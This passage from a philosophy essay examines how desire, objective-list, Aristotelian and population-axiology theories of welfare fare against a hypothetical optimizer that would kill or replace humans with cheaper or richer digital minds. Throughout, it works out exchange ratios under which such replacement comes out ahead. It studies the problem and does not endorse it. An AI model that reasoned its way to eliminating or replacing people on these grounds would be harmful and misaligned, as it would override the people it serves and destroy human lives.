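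McMahan argues that the debit view is untenable, even with an appeal to preference-independent value. He begins with Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. A *conditional* desire matters only if one is going to stay alive. The desire for a drink of water is usually conditional, since a person who is about to die painlessly has no need to quench a future thirst. A *categorical* desire, such as the desire to write a book or see one's children grow up, gives a person a reason to stay alive to satisfy it. McMahan accepts that the debit view fits many conditional desires, because satisfying them only removes something bad. But we can infer little about categorical desires from Singer's example of thirst.

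Everyone begins life with no desires, acquires conditional ones and only later develops categorical ones. Suppose that acquiring a categorical desire put a person in deficit, and satisfying it only brought them back to zero. On a theory based on preferences alone, people could then be badly off or neutral, but never well off, and no life could be worth living. McMahan concludes that developing and satisfying a desire must be a positive good for the one who has it. He argues that if this is good for an existing person, it should also be good when the desire belongs to someone newly created.

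A defender of the debit view might reply that we want to acquire new desires because we already want to go on having a good life. McMahan asks what a good life could consist in, on that view, other than satisfying the desires one already has. If satisfying new desires does nothing for us, it is hard to see why we should want them when they might be frustrated. He also cites Bertrand Russell, who thought people cannot be happy unless they lack something they want. Working toward a goal can be good for people, and they would soon run out of goals if they never acquired new desires.

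An antifrustrationist could accept much of this and still distinguish a life worth starting from a life worth continuing. On this view, no life would be worth starting for the sake of its satisfied desires, but most people would still have strong reason to go on living, because death would frustrate desires they already have. This position seems coherent, but few desire theorists would want to accept its implication that a long life full of achieved ambitions is no better for the person who lives it than a life without ambitions.

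McMahan's other argument is a dilemma about how much priority preferences should have over preference-independent value. Let *k* be the weight of a frustrated desire relative to the same amount of preference-independent value. Suppose that each life in the example contains as many units of preference-independent value as it has good years, and that the optimizer designs the new minds in A so that all their desires come true. Killing the person for A then gains 40,000 − 40 = 39,960 units of preference-independent value and frustrates 40 units of desire. Replacement comes out ahead if

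40*k* < 39,960, or *k* < 999.

The ordinary child has 80 units of preference-independent value and 0.8 units of frustrated desire. Leaving aside the parents' own wishes, creating the child is an improvement only if

0.8*k* < 80, or *k* < 100.

A weight of 50 therefore permits both births and replacement, while a weight of 1,000 blocks this replacement but makes it wrong to have the child. No weight gives both results Singer wants. Even a weight of 1,000 would not block replacement by a more efficient group of new minds. Only absolute priority for preferences would block replacement at every exchange ratio, but then creating anyone who will have even one frustrated desire would be wrong. McMahan's own solution relies on stronger reasons to benefit existing beings and on rules against killing, not on the debit view.

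Singer has since become a hedonist. McMahan wondered how this affected Singer's position on replacing persons, but came to think that it made no difference, because preference utilitarianism had never protected persons from being replaced.

### Minds that are easy to please

Without the debit view, a new satisfied desire counts as a gain, so an optimizer would look for the desires that take the fewest resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want someone to press a particular red button at least once. The universe already contains more than fourteen stars, so satisfying the first desire takes no resources beyond those needed to run the mind. Shulman and Bostrom add that there is less doubt about whether digital minds can have desires than about whether they can have pleasures. If a desire is whatever best explains a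 system's goal-directed behavior, together with its beliefs, then digital minds can clearly have desires, whether or not they feel anything.

How much such a mind adds to the total depends on how strong its desire is, and strength is hard to compare across minds. In the standard theory of rational choice, a utility function *u* assigns numbers to outcomes that represent an agent's preferences, including its preferences between gambles. For any positive number *a* and any number *b*, the function *a* × *u* + *b* represents the same preferences. We could therefore score the star-lover's satisfaction as 1 or as 1,000 without changing any prediction about its choices. So its choices alone can't show whether it wants fourteen stars as much as a human wants to live.

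One solution is to put every agent's desires on the same scale, so that each agent counts equally. This stops any mind from dominating by the strength of its desires, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital thermostat might then get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. The 50,000 tiny minds in B would count for 50,000 times as much as the person. Another solution is to set the weights by bargaining power, which Shulman and Bostrom think comes dangerously close to "might makes right". Such weights would not protect people from an optimizer that can do as it likes.

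Weighting desires by the emotions and mental complexity behind them would favor humans over thermostats, but not obviously over the rich minds in A, who could have more emotion and complexity than humans do.

### Which desires should count

Many desire theorists already exclude some desires, for reasons unrelated to digital minds. Someone who wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that they are allergic to cherries, is no better off for getting it. Singer's version therefore counts the desires people would have if they were fully informed and thinking calmly. This excludes the desire for pie but not the star-lover's desire, since the star-lover could know everything about astronomy and still want fourteen stars.

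A stricter theory might count only reasonable desires. Philosophers often discuss a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton, and some deny that success would make his life go better. Whether the stricter theory excludes the star-lover depends on what makes a desire reasonable. If a reasonable desire must aim at something worthwhile, such as knowledge or friendship, then a list of worthwhile things largely determines which desires count, and the theory starts to resemble an objective-list theory. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood instead defends a theory that counts people's actual desires, and argues that ill-informed, pointless and artificially aroused desires give no reason to abandon it.

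A requirement that minds endorse their desires is easier for a designer to satisfy. The star-lover would need a further desire to be the kind of mind that wants fourteen stars, which might take a little more computing power but no additional stars.

The most demanding proposal is that a desire must involve feeling. Derek Parfit imagined a harmless drug that gives no pleasure but leaves the user with a strong desire for another dose every morning. An addict with a guaranteed supply would satisfy a strong desire every day, yet few people would think addiction had improved their life. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses an explanation from Heathwood's later work. Heathwood distinguishes a mere disposition to pursue something from *genuine attraction* to it, and argues that only genuine attraction contributes to welfare.

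This filter would exclude a star-lover that is little more than a line of code. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that designers could add whatever feelings or behavior a theory requires, including joy, stress and focused attention. They could also give digital minds close analogues of human desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources. A filter that requires real achievements or real friends would increase the resources needed, though digital minds could be real friends to one another. The filters lower the exchange ratio because the optimizer must build richer minds, but they don't give it a reason to prefer the minds that already exist.

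### Desires without experiences

If desires don't have to involve feeling, a being with no experiences might have welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems may be such beings. They focus on *language agents*, which combine a large language model with files that record the agent's observations, plans and goals in plain English. In a 2023 experiment, Park and colleagues placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans.

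Whether the agent wanted a party depends on what a desire is. On one common account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On another, a system has desires if treating it as a rational agent explains its behavior well. Many philosophers also require an inner representation that has meaning and helps cause behavior. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in the agent's files meet this requirement too. The agent would not have wanted a party if a desire were a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of getting something, and perhaps also if desires had to work as they do in the human brain.

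They conclude that having welfare need not depend on consciousness. Other philosophers dispute this. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory do not imply that current AI systems have welfare. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that dropping the consciousness requirement has stranger implications than keeping it.

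An optimizer that counted unfelt desires could replace existing beings by turning all available matter into planners that get everything they want and experience nothing. By Singer's definition this would be a Nonsentient Universe, yet the objective could rank it far above the Peopled Universe. Doubts about whether machines can feel gave a hedonistic optimizer some reason to hesitate, but they would not matter here. A desire theorist can avoid this by counting only felt desires, which seems a sensible amendment. The optimizer would then have to build conscious minds, and the question would again be how few resources it would need to do so.

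### What existing people want for others

People also have desires that extend beyond their own lives. They want their children to flourish, and many want humanity to continue. On a desire theory, an optimizer can't satisfy these desires by lying to people or making them feel content, because the desires are satisfied only if what people want actually happens. These desires also count against letting humanity dwindle, even if everyone now alive lives out a full life.

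But if the optimizer adds up all desires, the desire for humanity to continue has finite weight. Suppose that each of 8 billion people has this desire, and that satisfying it is worth one good year to each of them, or 8 billion units in total. At an exchange ratio of 1,000, supporting one more human for 80 good years uses resources that could have produced 80,000 units in new minds. Satisfying the desire therefore justifies supporting about 100,000 future human lives, or 1,000 people at a time for 100 generations. If existing people would be satisfied with that, the optimizer has reason to keep a small colony. If they want billions of humans to flourish for millions of years, the optimizer will leave the desire unsatisfied, because the same resources would produce more welfare in new minds.

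The limit is different on the debit view. If each future life leaves a debit of 0.8, the same 8 billion units can offset 10 billion lives. This calculation leaves out what those future people would themselves want.

Other people's desires can also count against someone's survival. In the National Humanities Center discussion, R. G. Frey, himself sympathetic to utilitarianism, imagined millions of people who intensely want one person dead, and asked why the victim's desire to live should outweigh all of theirs. Singer replied that all desires count at the most fundamental level, even a sadist's. But victims suffer far more from torture than sadists suffer from going without it, so he thought we should have laws and attitudes that give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions. This seems right for human societies, but it depends on how the desires in fact add up. Zuolo similarly objects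 that Singer can't rule out a case in which one self-conscious being can satisfy its stronger preferences only by killing another.

An optimizer could create such a case because it chooses what the new minds want. It would have little reason to make minds that want humanity to survive, since satisfying them means supporting humans. Minds that want fourteen stars take fewer resources to satisfy, and minds that want humanity gone would take no extra resources to satisfy once the optimizer had replaced everyone.

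## If welfare is a list of goods

People would see little of a good life in a mind that wants fourteen stars and gets them, because it knows almost nothing, accomplishes nothing and has no friends. Objective-list theories can explain why that matters. Shulman and Bostrom name knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and aesthetic appreciation as common items on such lists, and note that these items must meet some external standard of success. For example, feeling knowledgeable isn't enough if one's beliefs are false.

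This seems to make existing people safer, because most of these goods need a complex mind and a real world. A bare reward circuit has no beliefs or plans, so it could have no knowledge or achievements, and it couldn't be anyone's friend. An elaborate illusion wouldn't provide knowledge or achievement either. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that stimulates the brain to give people the pleasure of any activity they choose. In his half of *Games and the Good*, a joint paper with Tasioulas, Hurka argues that people connected to the machine may think they are curing cancer or climbing Everest, but their beliefs are false and they never reach a goal. They lack what he calls "rational connection to reality", which takes the form of knowledge in theory and achievement in practice.

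A list theory therefore gives an optimizer reason to build minds that can think, plan and act on something real. Such minds presumably use more resources than euphoric circuits, so the exchange ratio falls. But nothing on the list so far requires the minds to be human.

### Designed minds and the goods on the list

Shulman and Bostrom argue that designed minds could have far more of many of these goods than humans can. To see how much more, it helps to have a way of measuring them, and Hurka offers a model for knowledge and achievement that he calls artificial but illustrative. Each item of knowledge is worth one unit, plus one unit for every other item it explains, directly or through intermediate steps. Someone who has counted the grains of sand on seven beaches knows seven unconnected facts, worth 7 units. Someone else knows one general principle that explains two narrower ones, each of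 which explains two particular facts. That is also seven items, but they are worth

7 + (2 × 3) + (4 × 1) = 17 units.

Achievement works the same way, with means and ends in place of explanations. A goal that the person reaches other than by luck is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal they reached as a means to it. Seven unrelated successes are again worth 7, while a successful plan with one main goal, two subgoals and four smaller steps is worth 17.

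In this model, deeper plans are worth more per goal. If every goal above the bottom level has two subgoals and the plan has *L* levels, it contains 2^*L* − 1 goals and is worth (*L* − 1) × 2^*L* + 1 units. A plan with three levels is worth about 2.4 units per goal, and one with twenty levels is worth about 19. The twenty-level plan has roughly a million goals, and few humans could carry out anything close to it. Shulman and Bostrom, who draw on the same account of achievement, imagine digital "super-achievers" that pursue ever more elaborate projects and never lose motivation or focus.

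Taken literally, the model would also assign high value to some dull projects. If each goal is a means to the next, a chain of *n* goals is worth 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units, so counting to a million might be worth about 500 billion. Hurka suggests preventing this by denying significant value to achievements whose subgoals are all of the same repetitive type, and by giving extra value to varied subgoals, to precision, and to goals that extend over more time or more objects. These changes would rule out counting to a million as a great achievement, but a capable digital mind could still have projects that are varied and precise as well as deep.

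The goals themselves can be trivial. Hurka thinks that getting a ball into a hole has no value in itself, and that golf is worth playing well because it is difficult. An optimizer could therefore provide achievement without much of a physical world. Two digital minds that play chess are really playing chess, and the winner has really won. Tasioulas, in his half of the paper, argues that play, not achievement, is the primary good in games, but there is no obvious reason digital minds couldn't play.

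Hurka does think an achievement is better if its result is also good. Success at chess is admirable, but less so than liberating a nation from oppression. He points out that if people could produce food and cure diseases by pushing a button, they could still farm and practice medicine, but their work would no longer have the extra value of feeding or curing anyone. An optimizer powerful enough to replace humanity could probably do most useful work itself, so the humans it kept would lose much of this extra value too. It could also leave some of that work to the new minds.

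Friendship looks harder to manufacture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, philosophers usually take it to involve mutual care, intimacy and shared activity. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that it might consist of loyalty, understanding of each other's personality and interests, and a history of past interaction. If so, a designer could combine these more efficiently, giving digital minds more friends and deeper friendships that lasted far longer. Implanted memories of a shared past presumably wouldn't count, since the friends would be wrong about what they had done together. But the rich minds in group A, with 4,000 good years each, would have plenty of time to live through a real shared past.

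As for virtue, Shulman and Bostrom observe that every adult human has a long record of moral failures. A digital mind could start life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation, and never do wrong. If a mind deserves less credit for good behavior when it is never tempted, the designer could include temptation and a character strong enough to resist it. A more awkward problem is that virtuous minds who knew their origins might be appalled that someone had killed people to make room for them. Their distress would count against replacement, but it would be only one bad thing in lives otherwise full of good ones.

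It is less clear whether such minds would have to feel anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that knowledge doesn't require consciousness, and that AI agents can have it because they can form beliefs by highly reliable methods. Knowledge without consciousness raises the same problem as unfelt desires. A list theorist can avoid it by agreeing with Veit that only sentient beings have welfare.

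Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object to the view that a being must be conscious for any goods to count toward its welfare. They imagine a being that behaves just like a human but has no experiences, and then give it a single constant experience of a plain white visual field. It would be strange if that experience made all the being's achievements start to count toward its welfare. An optimizer could also easily design minds that meet this requirement. A stricter list might require each good to involve feeling, as some desire theories require of desires, but designed minds could meet that requirement too.

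### Goods tied to a history

The goods so far have been general ones, such as knowledge or friends, that any suitable being could have. But people also value particular things, such as a thirty-year friendship with a particular person, finishing their own book, or seeing their own children grow up. These goods are *history-bound*, because only someone with a particular past can have them. A newcomer's life, however impressive, can't contain the completion of somebody else's life's work.

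If a friendship were valuable only because of the friend's wit, kindness and loyalty, people would lose nothing by exchanging that friend for someone equally witty, kind and loyal, and they ought to "trade up" when someone better comes along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this surely objectionable, and reports that philosophers have usually tried to avoid it by appealing to the history that friends share. Grau's *Love and History* similarly argues that we can't properly understand how love depends on history without appreciating that the beloved is irreplaceable. Whether a shared past justifies loyalty to a friend or only explains it remains a puzzle, but it seems clear that most people lose something when one friend replaces another.

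The value of work can also depend on a person's history. Portmore argues that reaching a goal adds more to people's welfare the more they have personally sacrificed for it, because redeeming their sacrifices is in itself good for them. On his view, finishing a book does more for a novelist who gave up twenty years of evenings with her family than for one who worked just as hard but enjoyed every minute. Someone killed halfway through life may leave many sacrifices unredeemed.

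These goods make replacement more expensive. Let *h* be the value of the history-bound goods that the person in our example would lose by dying, in addition to the 40 units we have already counted. On the total view, keeping the person beats A only if

40 + *h* > 40,000, or *h* > 39,960.

The person's friendships and unfinished projects would have to be worth about a thousand times as much as everything else in their remaining life. Suppose that on a generous list they are worth nine times as much, so *h* = 360. The exchange ratio then falls from 1,000 to 100 for A and from 1,250 to 125 for B. Replacement is still better on the total view, and a large enough group of new minds will outweigh any finite *h*.

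The existing person has a real advantage at the moment of choice, but mostly because they started earlier. New beings will also have histories. The rich minds in A start with none, but over 4,000 good years they would form long friendships, make sacrifices for their projects and finish some of them. If history-bound goods multiply the value of the person's remaining life by ten and do roughly the same for the new minds, the comparison is 400,000 to 400, and the ratio is back to 1,000.

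Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, says that if the *Mona Lisa* were destroyed, new and more impressive works might restore the quantity of value in the world but would not fully replace the loss. The same seems true of friendships. But restoring the quantity is enough for an optimizer that maximizes a sum. Bradford connects irreplaceable value with reasons to preserve and protect things, which work differently from contributions to a life's welfare. If history-bound goods matter only because they add to welfare, an optimizer will give them up whenever it can get more welfare elsewhere.

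### Flourishing as one's own kind of being

Another way to resist super-beneficiaries is to deny that the same list of goods applies to every being. On an Aristotelian view, a being does well to the degree that it realizes its *telos*, or essential nature, so a cat is no worse off for never learning geometry. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Dale Dorsey as saying that the best life for a cat depends on what makes a cat a cat.

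Višak defends a related theory of welfare as self-fulfillment, and concludes that a dog or squirrel that is as well off as it can be is doing just as well as a human at their best. Višak's *Capacity for Welfare across Species* develops this into the general claim that beings with different mental abilities have the same capacity for welfare. The opposing view often relies on a list of goods. Shelly Kagan argues that humans are generally better off than simpler animals because humans can have goods such as friendship and achievement, according to Faria's (2024) review of the book. Višak asks why an animal that is solitary by nature should be worse off for having no friends.

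This approach seems to limit what designed minds can gain. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have a telos, which might come from their creator's intentions or the process that shaped them. Such minds could flourish at least as well as humans and probably somewhat better, but it is unclear what it would mean for them to flourish a thousand times as much. Suppose, then, that every fully flourishing being scores 1, whatever the size of its mind. Suppose also that the person and all the new minds flourish for the same 40 years, so that lifespan doesn't affect the comparison.

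| | Person | A: ten rich minds | B: 50,000 tiny minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in good human years | 40 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Exchange ratio | – | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Welfare if each flourishing being scores 1 | 1 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Exchange ratio | – | 10 | 50,000 |

The rich minds now beat the person by only 10 to 1, because each of them has lost its hundredfold advantage. But each tiny mind has also lost its disadvantage. It used to count for a fortieth of the person and now counts for just as much, so the tiny minds win by 50,000 to 1. A theory that seemed to protect humans from giants leaves them far more exposed to minds that need few resources. (The limit on the rich minds is also fragile. According to Faria, Višak holds that longer lives allow for more welfare. If the rich minds flourished for 4,000 years instead of 40, their ratio would return to 1,000.)

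The problem is worse if the optimizer can choose what the new beings are. Human nature is so complicated that few people realize all of it, but the optimizer could create beings with natures simple enough to realize completely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Voyager, an AI agent from 2023 that plays the video game *Minecraft*. When it works out how to make a new item, it saves the instructions and uses them to make more complicated things. They argue that a theory of this kind suggests Voyager, or something like it, could have significant welfare over time, since its designers built it to perfect its abilities. Even if they are wrong about Voyager, a program whose only purpose is to press one button could fully realize its nature within a second, if its creator's intentions are enough to give it one.

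Višak faces a similar objection about insects. If an insect can be as well off as a human, perhaps we should promote climate change, since a warmer world might contain many more insects. She mainly replies that existing can't be better or worse for a being than never existing, so there is no reason to create happy insects. This is a claim about population rather than welfare, and a defender of the total view would reject it. Faria adds that most insects die young and painfully, but an optimizer could prevent that, as it could in Sebo's case.

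A more direct response is to give different kinds of beings different ranges of welfare. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, describe a simple model in which every subject's welfare ranges from −1 at worst to 1 at best. They warn that using the same range for every subject may be a mistake, and suppose for illustration that an elephant's range is −0.9 to 0.9 while an ant's is only −0.009 to 0.009. If a tiny mind's range were likewise a hundredth of a human's, each tiny mind would score 0.01 and B's ratio would fall from 50,000 to 500. The ratio would fall below 1 only if each tiny mind counted for less than a fifty-thousandth of a human.

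However, if some beings have a smaller welfare range than humans, it is hard to see why others couldn't have a larger one. If a rich mind's range extends to 100, A's ratio is again 1,000. A theorist could insist that ranges rise with mental complexity only up to the human level, but this looks suspiciously convenient, and A would still be ahead by 10 to 1.

Perhaps the scores of different kinds of beings can't be compared at all. Fischer and Sebo report that Christine Korsgaard and others think a life can be assessed only by the standards of its own form of life. We could say that one elephant has a better life than another elephant, but not that it has a better life than an ant. An optimizer with this theory couldn't add up human and digital welfare. As with pleasures that have no common measure, its objective would license replacing everyone without requiring it. It could still compare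 existing people with other humans, since they share a form of life.

### Variety and the human form of life

A list theorist might say that a good life needs many goods, and that a surplus of one can't make up for the absence of the others. A simple way to express this is to multiply the goods instead of adding them. If a human has 1 unit each of knowledge, achievement, friendship and virtue, the product is 1. A mind with 1,000 units of knowledge and nothing else scores 0. This excludes the button presser and all the tiny minds with only a mild pleasure. But a mind with three times as much of each good as a human scores 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, so multiplying makes all-round superhuman minds even more attractive than adding does.

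Variety could also matter between lives. An optimizer that gave less weight to near-duplicates would have less reason to run the same perfect life 50,000 times. This probably isn't a theory of welfare, because a life doesn't go worse for the one living it just because someone elsewhere is living a similar one. Variety might still be part of what makes an outcome good, but valuing it would protect humanity only as one kind of life among others, and a small sample of humans might be enough. Shulman and Bostrom expect that some digital minds could differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so an optimizer would still have plenty of variety without us.

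The list could instead include things that only humans can have, such as living in a human body or belonging to a human family. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns defends a similar condition, though as an account of what humanity is and why it is valuable, not as a theory of welfare. Many philosophers who worry about human extinction say they value intelligence, art, science and moral progress. Finneron-Burns points out that uploaded minds or conscious AIs could carry on all of these, and could even complete humanity's unfinished business. Anyone who would still regret the loss of humans has to explain why human bodies matter. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she answers that it matters to *us* that humans write the symphonies, even if it may make no difference from the point of view of the universe whether humans or robots do.

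This seems a fair description of how many people feel, but it is hard to defend as an item on a list of objective goods, which is supposed to cover what is good for a being whatever anyone's attitude to it. Imagine digital emulations of two old friends who remember everything, have the same conversations as before and care about each other just as much. Anyone who scores their friendship at zero because they lack human bodies has to give a reason, and "they are not like us" is a weak one. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favoring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and warn that people have used similar doctrines to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. A theory on which only human goods count would also have the odd implication that nothing is good for a dog.

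Accepting all this would still not protect existing people. An optimizer that counted only human lives could replace them with other humans, perhaps with genes altered to make them healthier, kinder and less hungry. If the newcomers got 10% more welfare from the same resources, they would have 44 units where an existing person would have had 40. The total view would require the exchange unless the optimizer had an even better option.

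## Adding up welfare across everyone

The total view accepts any replacement that increases total welfare, even replacing humans with slightly happier humans, so the problem may lie in how the view adds up welfare across individuals.

Let *n* be the number of beings who ever live and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ their lifetime welfare. Greaves's *Population axiology* sets out the total and average views in roughly this way, along with *critical-level* views. On a critical-level view, a new life adds its welfare minus a fixed amount *c*, so it improves the outcome only if its welfare is above *c*. *Prioritarians* hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and a common way to express this is to add up the square roots of everyone's welfare. The table applies all four formulas to the person with 40 good years left, using a critical level of 10.

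| View | Formula | Keep the person | A: ten rich minds | B: 50,000 tiny minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | w₁ + … + wₙ | 80 | 40,040 | 50,040 |
| Average | (w₁ + … + wₙ) ÷ n | 80 | 3,640 | about 1 |
| Prioritarian | √w₁ + … + √wₙ | about 8.9 | about 639 | about 50,006 |
| Critical-level (c = 10) | (w₁ − c) + … + (wₙ − c) | 70 | 39,930 | −449,970 |

The total and prioritarian views require B, the other two require A, and none favors keeping the person. All four count everyone who ever lives, so killing people doesn't take them out of the calculation. Someone who dies at 40 still counts as a life worth 40 units. An optimizer that follows the average view therefore can't raise the average just by killing people who are less happy than most, if their remaining years would have been good.

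A prioritarian optimizer would replace a person who has 40 good years left with three tiny minds, though prioritarianism might seem the most likely of the four to protect someone who stands to lose half a life. The theory accepts a smaller total for the sake of the worse off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, two people with 50 units each do better than one with 81 and one with 25, because √50 + √50 is about 14.1 and √81 + √25 is 14. A new being starts from zero, where each unit counts most, so a tiny mind's single unit adds 1. The person's last 40 years add only √80 − √40, or about 2.6, which three tiny minds outweigh. The exchange ratio is 3 ÷ 40, so total welfare falls.

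The encyclopedia uses the name *Super-repugnant Conclusion* for the general result that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a very happy one, even if the huge population has less total welfare. Prioritarians can avoid this result by averaging the square roots or by adding a critical level. In the example, averaging the square roots gives about 8.9 for keeping the person, 58 for A and 1 for B, so A, the option with the rich minds, still ranks highest.

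The result on a critical-level view depends on *c*. Replacing the person with A is an improvement if

40,040 − 11*c* > 80 − *c*, or *c* < 3,996,

and replacing the person with B is an improvement if

50,040 − 50,001*c* > 80 − *c*, or *c* < 0.9992.

Any critical level between these two figures blocks B and permits A.

### Why tiny minds lose and rich minds win

Average and critical-level views compare each newcomer with a standard. On the average view, the standard is how well off everyone else is, and on a critical-level view it is *c*. A tiny mind with a lifetime welfare of 1 falls below any standard that a human life would comfortably meet, so adding more such minds makes things worse. A rich mind with a lifetime welfare of 4,000 is far above that standard. These views therefore protect people from being replaced by beings who are worse off, but not by beings who are much better off.

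Philosophers gave these views this form to avoid Parfit's repugnant conclusion, which B closely resembles. In both, the number of lives makes up for the low welfare in each, but B also involves killing someone, whereas Parfit was only comparing populations. Tännsjö (2002), in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, adds that hedonistic utilitarians should state the conclusion in terms of sentient beings rather than people, which makes it even more similar to B.

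Tännsjö thinks we should accept the conclusion, and there is a serious argument for doing so. Take 100 people with 80 units each, and add another 100 with 40 units each, without affecting the first group. It is hard to see how adding worthwhile lives could make things worse. If all 200 people had 61 units instead, that would be better than the unequal population, because welfare would be higher on average and more equal. So 200 people at 61 are better than 100 at 80. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, repeating these steps eventually leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

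Average and critical-level views reject the step of adding worthwhile lives, but they can rank creating miserable beings above creating beings with worthwhile lives. Suppose the person lives to 80 and the optimizer must also create either 50,000 tiny minds or one miserable being with a lifetime welfare of −50. The tiny minds bring the average down to about 1, and the miserable being brings it down only to 15, so creating the miserable being is better on the average view. With a critical level of 10, creating the tiny minds lowers total value by 450,000 units, while creating 1,000 miserable beings lowers it by 60,000. Greaves calls this the *Sadistic Conclusion* and notes that it gets harder to accept as the critical level rises. If the level is low, the view implies something very like the repugnant conclusion.

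A critical level of 3,996 or above would stop the optimizer from creating the rich minds. The optimizer would also keep the existing person alive, because it has to subtract *c* for that life whatever happens, and further good years still add to the sum. But it would prevent existing people from having children, because every child who lived 80 good years would count as a loss of at least 3,916 units.

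The average view's protection against tiny minds is also less secure than the table suggests, because in practice other beings always exist too. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that when enough beings exist whom a choice doesn't affect, the average view converges to a critical-level view, with the critical level roughly equal to those beings' average welfare. If they were all humans, B would probably still fail. But Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens alive at any one time, and farmers kill most chickens raised for meat within eight weeks. If all sentient animals count and ants are sentient, the average could easily be below 0.9992 good human years. The average view would then favor B over keeping the person.

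Once the rich minds existed, humans would be in the position of the tiny minds. In A the average is 3,640, and one more human with 80 good years would lower it to about 3,343. An optimizer following the average view would then prevent human births even if the new humans used no resources. Sebo makes a similar point about our intuitions: a large human population would look like a repugnant conclusion to a few giants, and like a utility monster to a crowd of insects.

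Some more complicated formulas are better at stopping crowds:

- Variable-value views multiply the average by a number that rises with population size toward a ceiling. With a low enough ceiling, no number of tiny minds can outscore the person. But A increases both the average and the size of the population, so every view of this kind prefers it.
- Geometrism, which Theodore Sider devised, ranks beings from best off to worst off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. If each weight is the previous one divided by 1.1, any number of tiny minds adds at most 10 units to the dead person's 40, which isn't enough to beat 80. The rich minds score about 27,000. As Greaves points out, geometrism also implies that moving 40 units from someone with 100 to someone with 20 makes things worse. Sider himself didn't recommend it.
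- Lexical total utilitarianism, which Mogensen discusses, scores each life twice, once for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and once for lesser goods. In its simplest form, any gain in the deep goods outweighs any loss of the lesser ones. If tiny minds have only lesser goods, no number of them can justify killing the person. However, the optimizer could put a trace of something deep into each of them. If the person stands to lose 10 units of deep goods and each of the 50,000 minds has 0.001, the minds win by 50 to 10.

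An optimizer can hedge between views by weighting each view's evaluation of the options by how likely the view is to be true. Greaves and Ord examine this method in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, it increasingly favors the options that rank higher on total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks those views are probably false. Suppose an optimizer gives the total view a 1% chance and the average view 99%, and treats their units as comparable. Replacing the person with B gains 49,960 × 0.01, or about 500, from the total view and loses 79 × 0.99, or about 78, from the average view. B therefore ranks above keeping the person, even though the optimizer is 99% confident in the view that ranks B lower.

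A better formula may not exist. Greaves describes a series of proofs that no population view can satisfy all of several conditions that each seem compelling. Every such proof so far assumes that the repugnant conclusion, or something close to it, is false, so accepting the conclusion avoids them all. This is a strong argument for the total view, and a problem for anyone who hoped to keep an optimizer from using it.

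### One swap at a time

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) argues that nearly all the standard views lead to a world without humans. His argument doesn't assume any one of them. He supposes that the resources for one happy human life could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare, which gives an exchange ratio of 1,000, as in A. According to his principle of *Beneficent Replacement*, any population containing a happy human would be better if ten of these beings replaced that human and everything else stayed the same.

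The principle implies that a future with 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries is better than one with 100 humans. A future with 98 humans and 20 super-beneficiaries is better still, and after 100 such swaps there are 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last future is better than the first and every mixture in between.

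If each human has welfare *h*, it is easy to see why the four views accept the swaps:

- On the total view, each swap adds 1,000*h* and removes *h*, for a gain of 999*h*.
- On the average view, the first swap raises the average from *h* to about 10*h*, and each later swap raises it further, up to 100*h*.
- On the prioritarian view, each swap adds 10 × √(100*h*) and removes √*h*, for a gain of 99√*h*.
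- On a critical-level view, each swap is an improvement if 10(100*h* − *c*) > *h* − *c*, which means *c* < 111*h*.

The critical level in the last case can be slightly higher than the super-beneficiaries' welfare. Each of them would then make the world worse, but ten of them together would make it worse by less than one human does. As Hong notes, a critical-level theorist who sets the level that high should favor extinction.

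Hong compares possible futures, so a swap need not involve killing. For someone already alive, the optimizer would weigh that person's remaining years against the newcomers' whole lives, as in our example. The four views would still favor A at any critical level below 3,996.

A total-view optimizer can compare the first future directly with the last, so it doesn't need the steps in between. The steps matter to people who hope for a compromise in which humans and digital minds share the world, because they have to say which swap is the first that fails to improve things, and why. Giving up transitivity would block the argument, but few philosophers are willing to do that, and an optimizer with cyclic rankings might have no highest-ranked act to take. The other way to block it is to say that human lives become more valuable as fewer of them remain. The total, prioritarian and critical-level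 views don't support this, because on them what a life adds doesn't depend on who else exists, and although it does on the average view, the dependence doesn't favor the last human. Of the views Hong surveys, only strong person-affecting views reject the principle, and his own alternative gives extra weight to the welfare of worse-off groups.

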